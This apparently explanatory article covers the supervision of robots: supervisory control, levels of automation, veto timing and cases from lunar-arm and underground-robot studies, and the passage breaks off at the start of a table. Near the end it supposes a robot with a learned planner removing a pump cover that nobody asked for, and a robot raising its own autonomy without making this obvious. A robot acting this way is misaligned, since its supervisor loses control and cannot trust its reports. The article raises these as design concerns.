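# Supervising robots: what the human supervisor decides, what the robot does alone, and how supervision fails

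## What a robot supervisor does, and how that differs from controlling the robot

A robot supervisor is a person who sets or changes a robot's goals and plans, watches the result and can intervene, but leaves the robot to work out and carry out its own movements. People supervise robots that work in factories, on the seabed, in space and on public roads. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control and contrast it with teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot directly and continuously from a distance. The difference is one of degree. Niemeyer (2016), in *Telerobotics*, describes a spectrum from direct control, where the user moves the robot without automatic help, to supervisory control, where commands and feedback are very high-level and the robot needs a good deal of intelligence of its own.

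Suppose a robot arm on a wheeled base has to fetch a part from a shelf. Under teleoperation, a person controls it with a joystick while watching a camera picture. She drives the base to the shelf, lines up the gripper, judges how far its fingers are from the part, closes them, guesses whether the grip is firm, lifts the part, and backs out. She makes dozens of small decisions, and nearly every one depends on what the picture showed after the one before. Under supervision, she picks the part from a list and sends the robot. The robot chooses its path, speed, angle of approach and grip force, and checks that the gripper is holding something. She still decides which part to fetch and whether to fetch it now, whether the robot may reach into the shelf while a colleague is standing beside it, and what happens if the shelf is empty.

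Thurston Brooks and Thomas Sheridan ran almost exactly this comparison at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) at the end of the 1970s, with a computer-controlled arm they named SUPERMAN. *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* describes how people fetched a tool from a rack while watching through television cameras. Hand control came in four forms: switches, a joystick, a master arm whose movements the working arm copied, and the same master arm with force feedback, which let the person feel what the gripper touched. Under supervision, the person fetched the tool by pressing one button. Across six jobs, supervision beat every form of hand control except the master arm with force feedback, which was slightly faster but more prone to errors.

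The result deserves some caution, partly because three people did four of the jobs and only one person did the other two. The recorded time for a supervised job included the time the person took to set it up by hand and the time the computer took to perform it, but not the time spent earlier teaching the computer its routine. Counting that time could reverse the result for a job that comes up only once.

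The person had more to do in some jobs than in others. One button was enough for the tool because the rack never moved relative to the arm. The nut did move from trial to trial, so the person first guided the hand to it and lined it up, then signalled the computer, which turned the nut, pulled back to test whether it was free, and repeated. In the digging job, the person chose where and when to dig and the computer did the scooping. Brooks and Sheridan, in *Superman*, call a task absolute if its position relative to the arm is known before the work starts, and relative if it is not. With their equipment, a person had to find the place for a relative task. A robot that can find the nut with its own camera takes over that step too.

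*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a report on a US National Research Council workshop, defines supervisory control in a strict sense and a broad one. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes a control loop through sensors, effectors (the parts that act, such as motors and grippers) and the surroundings. Closing the loop means repeatedly comparing sensor readings with the target and correcting the difference without waiting for a person. In the broad sense, the computer only has to turn a command into detailed actions, even without such feedback. An arm that reaches to a stored position and shuts its gripper whether or not a part is there meets only the broad definition. Sheridan and Hennessy point out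 that the supervisor may be unable to tell which kind of machine she has, because she sees and acts through the computer in both cases. If she wrongly believes that the arm checks its own grip, she has no reason to check it herself.

The older literature calls anyone at the controls an operator. Later authors reserve the word for a person who controls the robot's individual actions, up to driving it directly. In *Towards a General Communication Concept for Human Supervision of Autonomous Robot Teams*, Petersen and von Stryk distinguish the supervisor, who usually specifies goals and intentions, from the operator, who interacts at the action level.

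### Meta-actions

A human supervisor acts on the robot's task rather than its motion. "Meta-action" is a convenient name for such an act, though robotics has no settled definition of the word. Used this way, it covers at least eight kinds of action.

| Meta-action | What the supervisor does | In the shelf job |
|---|---|---|
| Assign | Gives the robot a task or a role | Sends it for a bearing from bay 4 |
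| Set limits | Bounds the place, speed, force or time | Bars it from the aisle during shift change |
| Approve | Lets a proposed plan or step go ahead | Accepts the route on the screen |
| Reorder | Changes the sequence of tasks | Puts the bearing ahead of the drive belts |
| Pause | Holds the task, meaning to resume it | Waits for a colleague to pass |
| Refuse | Turns down a plan or request | Rejects a reach across an open crate |
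| Change the level of automation | Shifts how much the robot settles alone | Requires a confirmation before every grasp |
| Stop | Ends the task | Cancels the fetch |

A level of automation is a step on a scale that describes how much of a function the machine performs and what authority the person keeps over it.

Real cases do not always fit one row. For a team of search-and-rescue robots, Petersen and von Stryk list commands such as telling a particular robot to search one region first or to search it again, which are clear cases of reordering and assigning. They also list confirming or discarding a robot's guess that it has found a victim or a fire, and judging whether a stretch of ground is passable. Here the supervisor supplies a fact, and the robot changes its plans in response. These still seem to count as meta-actions, since the supervisor commands no wheel or joint.

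A person using SUPERMAN could switch from supervising the arm to operating it in a fraction of a second. To interrupt a running routine, she could press a stop button, which froze the arm until she signalled it to continue, or pull on the control stick, which gave her control of the arm. Pressing the button is a meta-action, so she remained a supervisor, whereas pulling the stick made her an operator.

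The two roles also need different information. An operator needs the robot's exact pose, its distance to obstacles and live video. Petersen and von Stryk argue that a supervisor can do without most of this if she knows each robot's health, its current and next task, and the mission's progress. She then needs maps and pictures only for particular decisions. They call this a situation overview. It uses less bandwidth, but it may not be enough when something unusual happens, because somebody has to choose in advance which events the robots will report.

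### Why signal delay gave rise to supervisory control

The idea came out of work on remote manipulators in the early 1960s, when engineers expected to handle objects on the moon from Earth. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how long a simple manipulation took when the signal was delayed. In some circumstances, they could predict this time from measures of performance that did not depend on the delay.

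The reason lies in how people cope. Faced with a late picture, a person makes a small move, stops, waits to see what it did, and then makes the next one. William Ferrell concluded that the time to finish grows in proportion to the number of these waits. In simplified form, if a job takes a time T₀ without delay and needs N waits of length d, then

T ≈ T₀ + N × d

A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the moon and come back, so a grasp that needs forty corrections would add about 104 seconds of waiting. At Mars, where the round trip takes minutes, the same grasp would take hours. The delay also means that if an object starts to slip, it will hit the ground before the person on Earth sees it move.

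Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed giving the remote unit a computer that could make limited decisions while people supervised it from home base. The computer makes the fast corrections there, with almost no delay, so people wait through the long delay once per instruction instead of once per correction.

Delay prompted the idea of supervisory control, but it isn't the only reason to use it. Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, reported an advantage for their form of supervisory control both with a 3-second delay and with a direct link. The SUPERMAN trials had no delay at all. Meanwhile, research had extended to undersea work, and *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of vehicles and their manipulators. Sudden failures of the link and sensors are a bigger problem there than a steady lag, because muddy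 water blocks the cameras' view and connections drop out. Brooks and Sheridan reasoned that when this happens, the vehicle should be able to carry on with the task, stop, or return to the surface on its own.

They also quote Sheridan's explanation of why human and machine belong together: engineers automate what they understand and can predict, and hope the supervisor will take care of the rest. The supervisor's work therefore consists of whatever the designers could not foresee, so nobody can fully write it down for her beforehand.

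### Sheridan's five functions

Sheridan broke the supervisor's work into five functions, which he came to call plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. (Sheridan and Hennessy have "instruct" for teach.)

Planning means deciding what the robot should do, within what constraints, and when it should finish, which requires some understanding of what the robot can do. Teaching means turning the plan into instructions the computer can execute, by writing a program, guiding the arm through a movement or choosing from a menu. Monitoring means watching the automatic work to check that it is satisfactory and making small adjustments while it continues. Intervening means interrupting the automatic control to end one task and start another, deal with an emergency by hand, or make a repair. Learning means using experience to improve the next plan.

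Three loops, running at different speeds, connect the functions. The fastest stays within monitoring. For example, the supervisor sees the robot take a corner too fast, lowers its speed limit and watches again. A slower loop leads from intervention back to teaching. If the gripper closes on the wrong box, she stops the job, corrects the instruction and restarts it. The slowest loop goes from intervention through learning to planning. After several weeks, she notices that most failed grasps happen on the bottom shelf and has the heavy parts moved up. The supervisor therefore tends to notice a bad instruction within minutes, but a bad plan may remain in use until somebody reviews many jobs.

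Some systems leave certain functions to automation. In a nuclear power plant, as Sheridan and Hennessy describe it, electronics trigger the primary safeguards in an extreme emergency, while the human supervisor takes the follow-up actions and entirely manages less threatening failures. They also give a much simpler example, a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. She is supervising because she overrides one automatic mode with another. In their account, the person's work in both cases is more intermittent than continuous and depends more on thinking than on hand-eye coordination.

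Sheridan's five functions still serve as a starting point, but they fit less well when the machine has more freedom. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced software developers direct AI coding agents and then asked them to draw how they supervised. Monitoring divided into watching, waiting, and reviewing the finished work. Intervention meant either teaching the agent again or fixing the work by hand, and learning meant updating reusable instructions. Because the researchers had shown participants Sheridan's diagram before they drew their own, the similarities are weak evidence for his scheme. The differences are more informative, especially the final review, which Sheridan does not list as a separate function.

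### Scholtz's roles and Norman's stages of action

Sheridan's functions describe what one supervisor does, but a working robot usually has several people around it. In *Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems*, Jean Scholtz of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguishes five roles by how people interact with the robot. The supervisor monitors the robot and makes sure that any necessary intervention goes to the right person. The operator works "inside" the robot, adjusting its control parameters, replacing one behaviour with another, or taking over and driving it. The mechanic deals with physical parts such as a camera. The teammate works alongside the robot and may give it commands that adapt a plan to the moment, but not commands that change the nature of the plan or mission. The bystander gives no commands but shares the robot's space,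 and so needs some idea of how it behaves.

In 2003 Scholtz tied these roles to the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's model of human action. Norman divides an action into seven stages: a person forms a goal, forms an intention, specifies an action, executes it, perceives the state of the world, interprets it, and evaluates the outcome against the goal. Someone who turns on a light goes through all seven, but with a robot, different people can handle different stages. The supervisor mainly perceives and evaluates, comparing what is happening with what she wanted. The operator and the mechanic mainly specify and execute actions, the operator on software and the mechanic on hardware. A teammate also acts, within goals that are already fixed. Only the supervisor may change the goals and intentions.

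That last rule concerns authority, regardless of skill. Even an operator who knows the robot far better than the supervisor does has no authority to decide that it should abandon one job for another. The rule also explains a difference from Sheridan, whose supervisor intervenes in the control loop herself. Scholtz's supervisor may hand the problem to someone else, and if she takes the joystick, she becomes an operator for that time.

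In elder care, one of the settings that Scholtz used, one person can easily pass through several roles. A caregiver might oversee a care home's robots from a tablet. She is supervising when she sees that a resident is alone and sends a robot to him. If the robot gets stuck at a door and she drives it through by remote control, she becomes its operator. If she then finds a smeared camera lens and wipes it, she is its mechanic. When she and the robot lift the resident out of a chair together, they are teammates. The resident's daughter, who steps aside in the corridor to let the robot pass, is a bystander and has to guess what it will do next. While the caregiver is busy with this one robot, the others have no supervisor unless someone else takes over the tablet.

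Scholtz compares the supervisor of a self-driving vehicle to a driving coach with a student at the wheel, who can relax as the student improves and speaks up only when she detects a possible problem. Scholtz acknowledges that the supervisor, unlike a driving coach, is not in the vehicle. Everything she knows about the road comes through a display, so someone has to work out what it must show for her to realise that she is needed.

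### In the loop and on the loop

A person is *in the loop* if the robot must wait for her approval before taking a step, and *on the loop* if the robot proceeds by itself while she watches and may intervene. The loop here is the cycle of decision and action, not the fast control loop that the computer runs. A supervisor who approves every fetch is in the loop, even though she does not control the arm's movements.

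If the person does nothing, the robot waits when she is in the loop but goes ahead when she is on the loop. This is the simplest way to tell the two arrangements apart.

Petersen and von Stryk define both arrangements precisely. With confirmation, the robot selects a solution, shows it to the supervisor with the alternatives, and does not begin until she has answered. With a veto, one timer sets how long the robot waits before it acts, and another sets how long the supervisor may object. If the robot waits 10 seconds and she has 30, she can still cancel the action after it has begun. If the robot waits 30 seconds and she has only 10, her time to object runs out before the robot acts, and she cannot abort the action once it starts. So "the human can veto" may describe two different amounts of control. When an action cannot be undone, such as letting go of a load, an objection after it starts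 is too late to help.

Requiring the supervisor to approve each step is probably safer for a few weighty decisions, but it limits the robot to the person's pace. Petersen and von Stryk also warn that a supervisor whose robots send her mostly trivial decisions may become complacent and overlook the wrong ones. A supervisor who watches from on the loop avoids that stream of requests but has to notice for herself when she is needed. Barshi writes that people in aviation have struggled to move from on the loop to in the loop in time since the early days of advanced automation. He borrows Sidney Dekker and David Woods's description of the worst kind of automation, "strong, silent, and wrong", and asks designers to remove at least the silence, because a pilot whose machine gives no sign of trouble cannot know when to step in.

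## Which tasks are left to the robot

Sheridan and Verplank had no machine that could do undersea work unaided, so their 1978 report set out a scale of ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. The scale includes cases where a person must approve an action before the computer takes it (in the loop) and cases where the computer acts unless a person vetoes it (on the loop).

Suppose a robot patrolling a chemical plant finds a pump bearing running hot and can command the pump to stop. The table applies the ten levels to this case, using the short version of the scale from *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011).

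| Level | What the computer does | With the hot pump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The supervisor works out what to do and stops the pump herself |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The robot lists every possible response |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It lists three: look again, send a technician, stop the pump |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends stopping the pump |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It stops the pump once she agrees |
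| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It stops the pump in 60 seconds unless she objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It stops the pump and tells her |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | It stops the pump and tells her if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | It stops the pump and tells her if its software rates the event as important |
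| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It stops the pump whatever she says |

Going from level 5 to level 6 moves the supervisor from in the loop to on the loop. If she has left her desk, the pump keeps running at level 5 but stops at level 6. The robot has the same freedom to act at levels 7, 8 and 9, which differ only in what it tells her afterwards.

According to its title, the original table describes only "a single elemental decisive step". A patrolling robot takes thousands of such steps, and they can be at different levels, so one number for the whole robot is not very informative. For example, the robot may steer round a puddle at level 10 and stop a pump at level 5.

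### A level for each function

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting on the decision. Each of these four functions has its own level of automation. The designer picks a trial level for each, then asks whether it would overload the person and whether she would still know what is going on, check the machine's work, and keep the skills she needs to take over. After that, the designer considers how reliable the automation is, how much harm a wrong decision could do, and how easily the parts fit together. Even very reliable automation can fail the first test if it would leave her unable to step in.

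The patrol robot shows how the levels can differ. Suppose its round has 80 inspection points. At each one it positions itself, aims its camera at the gauge, takes a thermal image, and retakes any blurred picture. Nobody gains anything by approving 80 photographs, and because the robot stands in the same spot every day, people can compare its pictures from week to week. The supervisor controls the list of points and the map of closed areas, and she can ask for another look. The list matters most, because she will not see anything the robot never inspects.

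The robot begins the analysis by turning the picture of a dial into a number and comparing it with that pump's history. If the bearing usually runs at 60 °C and today reads 78 °C, the robot flags it. Software makes these comparisons quickly, and repetition doesn't make it less accurate. The supervisor sets the alarm threshold and works out the explanation, since she may know something that isn't in the robot's data, such as that the pump has carried an extra load since the morning. If nobody has tested the software on that type of gauge, she should read the picture herself.

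Different decisions need different levels. Going back for a second look uses ten minutes of battery, so the robot can do that alone and report it, at level 7. Sending a technician takes up that person's time and puts them next to a hot machine, so the robot should only recommend it, at level 4. Stopping the pump could halt production or, if the pump circulates coolant, create a worse danger than a worn bearing, so that decision should probably go no higher than level 5. If a pump has to stop within seconds, a separate protection system is better suited to make the decision than a robot that is only sometimes nearby.

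The robot chooses where to step on a staircase, keeps its distance from people and halts if someone walks out in front of it. A supervisor watching on a screen would react too late to make these corrections, but she can still start and cancel movements. If the robot also has an arm that can close valves, it should control its own grip and turning force, but begin the turn only after she has approved it. She needs to approve it because closing a valve changes the plant, and opening it again may not restore the earlier state.

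### Reasons to delegate a task, and reasons to keep it

Some tasks are left to the robot because a human supervisor could not react in time. A robot that slips on a wet step, for example, has a fraction of a second to recover. When the link is delayed, as it is to the moon, the robot also has to handle some slower events itself.

Even when the link is poor, a better display can let a person keep control instead of giving the robot more autonomy, at least where a computer can predict the robot's motion. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank considered submersibles without a cable, whose pilots would have to steer by slow-scan video, a series of still pictures that arrive at intervals. He proposed laying a "predictor" over the picture to show where the vehicle ought to be by now. With the predictor, people in simulations controlled the vehicle well in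 conditions that otherwise made control practically impossible.

Repetition favours the robot for two reasons. It repays the effort of teaching the task, and it builds up a record from which people can estimate reliability. How much reliability is enough depends on what an error costs. Let p_r be the robot's error rate on a decision, p_h the supervisor's, C the cost of an error, and W the cost of her time and of waiting for her. If the robot makes more errors than she does, she should keep the decision when

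(p_r − p_h) × C > W

Suppose the robot is wrong once in 200 cases, the supervisor is wrong once in 1,000, and asking her costs $2. The difference in error rates is 0.004, so asking her is worth the cost only when an error would cost more than $500. Misreading a gauge that the robot will check again on its next round costs much less than that, while a mistaken shutdown costs much more. Errors in irreversible acts are usually expensive because nobody can reduce the cost by correcting them later.

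The calculation has two weak points. It uses the supervisor's error rate when she is paying attention, but her attention may not last through a long shift. It also treats p_r as known, but the robot's error rate in dry, well-lit corridors is a poor guide to its error rate in fog or with a new type of gauge. When conditions fall outside the robot's tested range, its error rate is unknown, which is a reason for the supervisor to keep the task.

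*Robotic Supervised Autonomy* (Li, 2019) distinguishes tasks by whether the robot can measure its own result. Li calls grasping an object an entry-level task because the rules are simple and the robot can detect whether it is holding something. Surgery takes years to learn, and even experts may disagree about whether an operation was done well. When they do, the robot has no agreed measure of its result, and Li treats expert opinion as the standard.

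However low a robot's error rate is, a person should decide what the goal is and who should bear a risk. A robot might estimate a 3% chance that a pump's bearing will fail before Friday, but someone responsible for the plant and for the people working near the pump should decide whether to run it until then.

*Automation*, a chapter of design guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets a stricter rule for aviation. It permits automation only where this improves the system's performance without reducing human involvement, awareness of the situation or performance in the intended task. Applied literally to robots, the rule would forbid most supervision, because a robot that steers itself reduces somebody's involvement in steering. The rule makes more sense for robots if "the intended task" means the part the supervisor keeps. The supervisor can then leave the walking to the robot,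 as long as she can still judge the pump.

### Scales made for robots

Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe a computer that chooses among options, but a robot also has to sense and move. In 2014 Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers published a ten-level scale of robot autonomy that specifies, for each level, whether the human, the robot or both do the sensing, planning and acting. The lowest levels are manual work and teleoperation. In assisted teleoperation, the person drives but the robot may step in, for instance to avoid an obstacle. In batch processing, the person makes the plan and the robot carries it out. With decision support, the person and the robot both work on plans, and the person chooses one.

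The next two levels are both shared control. At the lower one, the person watches and intervenes when the robot is having difficulty, while at the higher one the robot asks her for help. Under executive control, she gives an abstract goal and the robot does the rest. Beer and colleagues reserve "supervisory control" for level 9, just below full autonomy, where the robot performs the whole task while a person continuously monitors it and can override it. Sheridan's use of the term is much broader and would also cover several of the levels below.

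Li proposes four levels of supervised autonomy, separate from the zero-to-five scale for cars that he describes in the same review. At level 1, a person sets a target state and the robot adjusts itself to reach it, without adapting to its surroundings. At level 2, the robot performs entry-level tasks under continuous, intensive supervision. At level 3, it performs specialist tasks, still under continuous supervision. At level 4, it is as reliable as a human expert and no longer needs close supervision, but it consults an expert when it judges that it needs one. Level 4 therefore depends on the robot recognising its own difficulties. Li does not test the scale.

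Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, doubt that a single scale can describe how work is divided between human and robot. They reviewed 500 research papers and found 235 that defined autonomy or implied a definition. In 178 of them, autonomy meant operating without human involvement. In many models of this kind, human and robot involvement add up to 100%, so 90% human involvement leaves 10% for the robot. Kim and colleagues instead put human involvement and robot involvement on separate axes. A teleoperated robot scores low on robot involvement and high on human involvement. A drone swarm typically scores high on both, because the drones pursue their own goals while a person stays closely engaged.

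The distinction may also explain some contradictory findings. One study that Kim and colleagues cite found that people trusted a robot more when it had more autonomy, and another found that they trusted it less. The first seems to have measured autonomy by how little people intervened, and the second by how capable the robot's thinking was.

### Who sets the level

Designers often fix a robot's level of autonomy in advance, but the right level can change within a shift, for example when contractors arrive, a lens fogs up, or the supervisor has to deal with a second alarm. Researchers have proposed many schemes for changing the level while the robot works, under names such as adjustable autonomy, sliding autonomy and adaptive automation.

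A supervisor who sets the robot's level of autonomy herself keeps her authority and can use knowledge that the robot lacks, such as the contractors' schedule. She also has to notice when a change is needed, quite possibly when she is busiest. A robot can respond to a fogged lens within a second, but if it changes level without making this obvious, she may still believe that it will ask before acting. Kim and colleagues describe a third option, a form of shared autonomy in which human and robot negotiate, each taking account of the other's level.

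The ten-level scale also applies to this decision. A robot might propose a new level and wait for approval, as at level 5, or announce the change and make it unless someone objects, as at level 6. One reasonable rule is to let the robot reduce its own freedom at once but make it ask before increasing it. This rule has exceptions, because a robot that starts waiting for permission halfway up a staircase could be in more danger than one that finishes the climb.

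### The objection from Coactive Design

Johnson and colleagues object to the whole approach. Their alternative, Coactive Design, starts from interdependence, the ways in which people and machines need or can help one another during a task. They argue that "autonomy" mixes up self-sufficiency, the ability to do a job without help, with self-directedness, freedom from outside control. Suppose a robot can find, choose and carry out an action, but does each only when a person requests or approves it. Calling it "semi-autonomous" hides the fact that it is fully self-sufficient but has no self-directedness.

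They also deny that the levels form a ranking. A computer that filters the options may have more power over the outcome than the person who chooses among them, if that person has no other way to find out what the options are. In the plant, for example, a robot that offers three responses to a hot bearing has already ruled out the rest.

A robot's level of autonomy also depends on how its task is defined. Johnson and colleagues point out that almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is narrow enough. The driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, were built to complete a course without help, but they could not have gone to a shop and bought groceries.

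Their most practical complaint is that levels give designers too little guidance. They propose that designers write down, for each step, what the human does, what the computer does, and what each needs from the other. For the approval to stop the pump, the supervisor needs a recent picture from the robot, along with its reasons and its confidence. The robot needs her approval, and facts such as whether the standby pump is out for repair. Some of these dependencies are hard, meaning the action cannot go ahead without them. Others are soft. The robot can manage without being told that the standby pump is out, but that information may prevent a bad recommendation. A robot that shows a bare "Approve?" button and one that explains itself are both at level 5, but the supervisor can make an informed decision only with the one that explains itself.

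In 2018 human factors researchers debated levels of automation in a journal special issue. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, David Kaber's opening paper noted several criticisms, including that some levels should not be used at all. In their response, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so the models' predictions fail to match practice. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, defended the concept, describing level of automation in her article's title as "a key aspect of autonomy design".

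Defenders of the levels can reply that a level was never meant to be a complete design. Parasuraman and his colleagues offered a revisable framework for deciding what to automate, and Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the published levels. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the scale as complete instructions for a design, but a weaker one to the example of the two approval screens, because no choice of level would lead a designer to build the better screen. Levels are still useful for settling who has authority over a step and what happens if nobody responds. The designer then needs something like Johnson's analysis to work out what information the supervisor and the robot must exchange.

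### When the robot chooses the subtasks

Sheridan and Verplank expected that better computer control would replace some human functions and increase the demands on other functions. Robots are now taking over functions such as breaking a job into subtasks. Traditionally, a supervisor or programmer had to turn "clear the table" into a sequence of steps. A vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements, can also produce those steps.

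Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, described such a model, π0.5, in April 2025. Given an instruction such as "clean the bedroom" and the current camera images, the model first generates a subtask in words, such as "pick up the pillow". It then uses those words to generate a short burst of movement, and it can choose a new subtask as the room changes. The model was trained partly on sessions in which expert users did the supervisor's old job, choosing subtasks one at a time while a robot carried them out.

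The company also had a human expert choose the subtasks during testing, expecting this to show the best possible performance. The model's own choices gave better results. The developer ran these tests itself, on household chores, and the model may have chosen subtasks that suited its own movements. It also made mistakes a person probably wouldn't make, such as repeatedly opening and closing a drawer while putting things away.

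Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, divides the work between two models. One plans the job and can search the web, for example to find local recycling rules before sorting rubbish. It passes each step in ordinary language to the other model, which moves the robot.

In terms of the four functions, the choice of subtask has moved from level 1 to level 7 or above. The person still sets the goal and the limits on the robot, approves risky steps and judges whether the room is clean enough. She now has to word the goal more precisely, because "clear the table" does not specify whether a half-finished letter is rubbish.

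When subtasks are described in plain words, the supervisor can easily set limits on them. She could let the robot pick up plates without asking, but require her approval for any subtask that involves a knife, medicine or the bin. But a robot whose subtask is "pick up the cup" can still knock over a vase on the way, so limits on speed, force and location have to apply to the motion itself.

It also becomes harder to tell when the robot has left its tested range. An engineer can list everything a scripted inspection robot will attempt, but nobody can do this for a robot with a learned planner that has been told to find out why a pump is hot. It might take off the pump's cover, which the supervisor didn't ask for or think to forbid.

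## Setting goals, approving plans and giving instructions

A supervisor cannot forbid actions she does not foresee, so she also has to tell the robot what she wants and check, before it moves, that the software has interpreted her instruction as she intended. Sheridan called this part of the work "teaching." Errors can occur at any step between her decision and the robot's movement.

*Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a person wearing a virtual reality headset selects a rock on simulated lunar ground by looking at it and pressing a button. An arm mounted on a rover picks up the rock, waits for the person to select a destination the same way, and then puts the rock there.

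### From a glance to a grasp

The headset measures where her eyes are and which way they point. Software extends a line from them into the scene,

r(λ) = o + λd, with λ ≥ 0

where o is the position of the eyes, d the direction of gaze and λ the distance along the line. The first thing the line meets becomes the candidate target. But people look at many things they don't want to pick up, a difficulty known as the Midas-touch problem. The software reduces it by considering only rocks while the gripper is empty and only placement areas while it is full. Eye trackers are also slightly inaccurate. This one had to be accurate to within 1°, which is about 1.7 cm at a distance of one metre. If her gaze lands just outside a target, the software still selects that target, unless a second one is equally close.

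Next, the software highlights the candidate in colour so that she can see whether it has picked the neighbouring rock. The highlight is less useful when she is choosing a destination, because it covers a whole surface, while the arm will aim for the exact point where her line of sight meets that surface. A red dot marks the point, but it moves whenever her eyes do.

The arm stays still until she presses a button to confirm. If her eyes drift slightly within the rock as she presses, the drift doesn't matter because the software has stored which rock she chose, but during placement the same drift changes where the rock will go.

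The software then turns the choice into positions in space. It looks up the centre of the rock, sends the open gripper to a point 5 cm above it, lowers the gripper to 1 cm below the centre, closes it and lifts the rock 30 cm. In the simulator these positions are exact. A real rover would have to estimate them from cameras and depth sensors, so it could highlight the right rock on the screen but reach for the wrong place.

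To follow the path, a controller converts the remaining distance into small joint movements 50 times a second. On the way, the arm may reach the limit of a joint's range, and on real ground it could also hit something. The controller treats a movement as finished once the gripper is within 1 cm of its target position. Because this test checks only the gripper's position, a movement can pass even if the rock sits crookedly in the fingers or rolls after the gripper releases it. The person has to look at the rock to know whether the job is done.

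### What the lunar arm study found

Sixteen people aged 21 to 29 used both this system and a joystick that controlled the arm continuously. In each trial they moved three rocks to a platform about 60 cm away. Each rock had to land in a 30 cm square in the coarse version of the task and a 10 cm square in the precise version. The rocks were 5 to 10 cm across.

In some trials, participants also had to respond to sounds. Some of these trials had a routine "connection test", which participants acknowledged by pressing either of two buttons. In others, they had to tell an oxygen alarm from a temperature alarm and press a different button for each. Every participant completed all twelve combinations of the two control methods, two levels of precision and three levels of monitoring, one of which had no sounds.

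| Measure | Joystick | Gaze and button |
|---|---|---|
| Time per rock | 47.65 s | 18.43 s |
| Time spent grasping | 27.8 s | 6.6 s |
| Time spent placing | 19.9 s | 11.8 s |
| Average error, coarse placement | 7.50 cm | 6.29 cm |
| Average error, precise placement | 2.43 cm | 4.12 cm |
| Successful precise placements | 135 of 144 | 126 of 144 |
| Workload score (0–100) | 32.54 | 18.26 |
| Share of looking time on the gripper | 32% | 8% |
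| Share of looking time on the platform | 20% | 39% |

The workload score comes from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about demands such as effort and frustration. Supervision was faster and felt easier, and people spent less time watching the gripper and more time watching the rock's destination.

The alarm sounds also slowed people less under supervision. In coarse placement, the sounds added 20.2% to the joystick time and 7.1% to the gaze time. In precise placement, they added 2.7% and 1.2%. The overall difference was statistically significant, but the difference within each condition was not after correction for multiple comparisons. People responded to the sounds about equally fast and accurately with both methods.

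The time saving is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. With the joystick, timing started when the person first moved the arm, so for the second and third rocks it seems to have included the trip back from the platform. With gaze control, timing started after the arm had returned to its waiting position. But a 60 cm return trip can hardly account for most of a 29-second gap. A more basic limit is that the study changed both how people chose a target and who moved the arm, so a mouse click followed by the same automatic movement might have done just as well.

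The joystick was better for precise placement. People using it could correct the rock's position until they released it, whereas people using gaze could not adjust it after pressing the button. The odds of failure were about twice as high with gaze. He et al. suggest letting the person take over for the final alignment, but they have not tested this or worked out when the person should take over.

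### Tasks fixed in advance

A supervisor can also give the robot a whole list of tasks before it leaves. *Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2023) describes an interface for rescue and inspection robots that shows the list, highlights the current task and draws the planned path on a map. While the mission runs, the supervisor can pause it, stop it, skip a task or go back one. She has to halt the mission to change it or to ask for something that the current behaviour doesn't support.

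A supervisor who uses a list of instructions must know what its writer assumed. "Go through the east door, then read the gauge" assumes that the door is open and that the reading still matters. If the door is shut, the robot will probably report a failure. If another team has already replaced the gauge, the robot will read it and report success. An unnecessary task can therefore go unnoticed, as can anything left off the list.

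A delayed link complicates this further, because the supervisor may have sent several commands whose results she has not yet seen. Johnston and Rabe addressed this problem in *Integrating AI Planning for Telepresence with Time Delays*, their 2006 work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) on a humanoid robot that stowed handrails under a delay of 2 to 10 seconds. For a job of n tasks, each lasting a time T, with a round-trip delay D, waiting for confirmation after every task takes n(T + D), while sending the commands one after another takes nT + D. With ten 5-second tasks and a 10-second delay, the job takes 150 seconds if the supervisor waits after each task and 60 seconds if she does not.

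If the supervisor works ahead and the robot drops the first handrail, she will have given the next few commands on the assumption that it is holding one. The software therefore counted a task as complete only after the robot had confirmed it. It flagged tasks that were late or done out of order, and it based any new plan on the robot's last confirmed state. It made a new plan only when the supervisor asked for one, so that the plan would not change while she was using it. But if she missed the warning, she could carry on with a plan that no longer worked.

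### One supervisor's hour underground

In the 2021 final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, the robots of the University of Colorado's Team MARBLE had a much looser goal, to explore and report what they found. Each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, such as backpacks, drills and phones, in a course of tunnels, urban spaces and caves, and only one person could supervise the robots. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) contains a log of what Team MARBLE's supervisor did.

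The supervisor first drove each of the team's four robots (two four-legged Spots and two wheeled Huskies) into the course. The robots then chose their own routes, except during five periods when the supervisor drove one of them again.

| Start (min:s) | Robot | Time driven | Purpose | Result |
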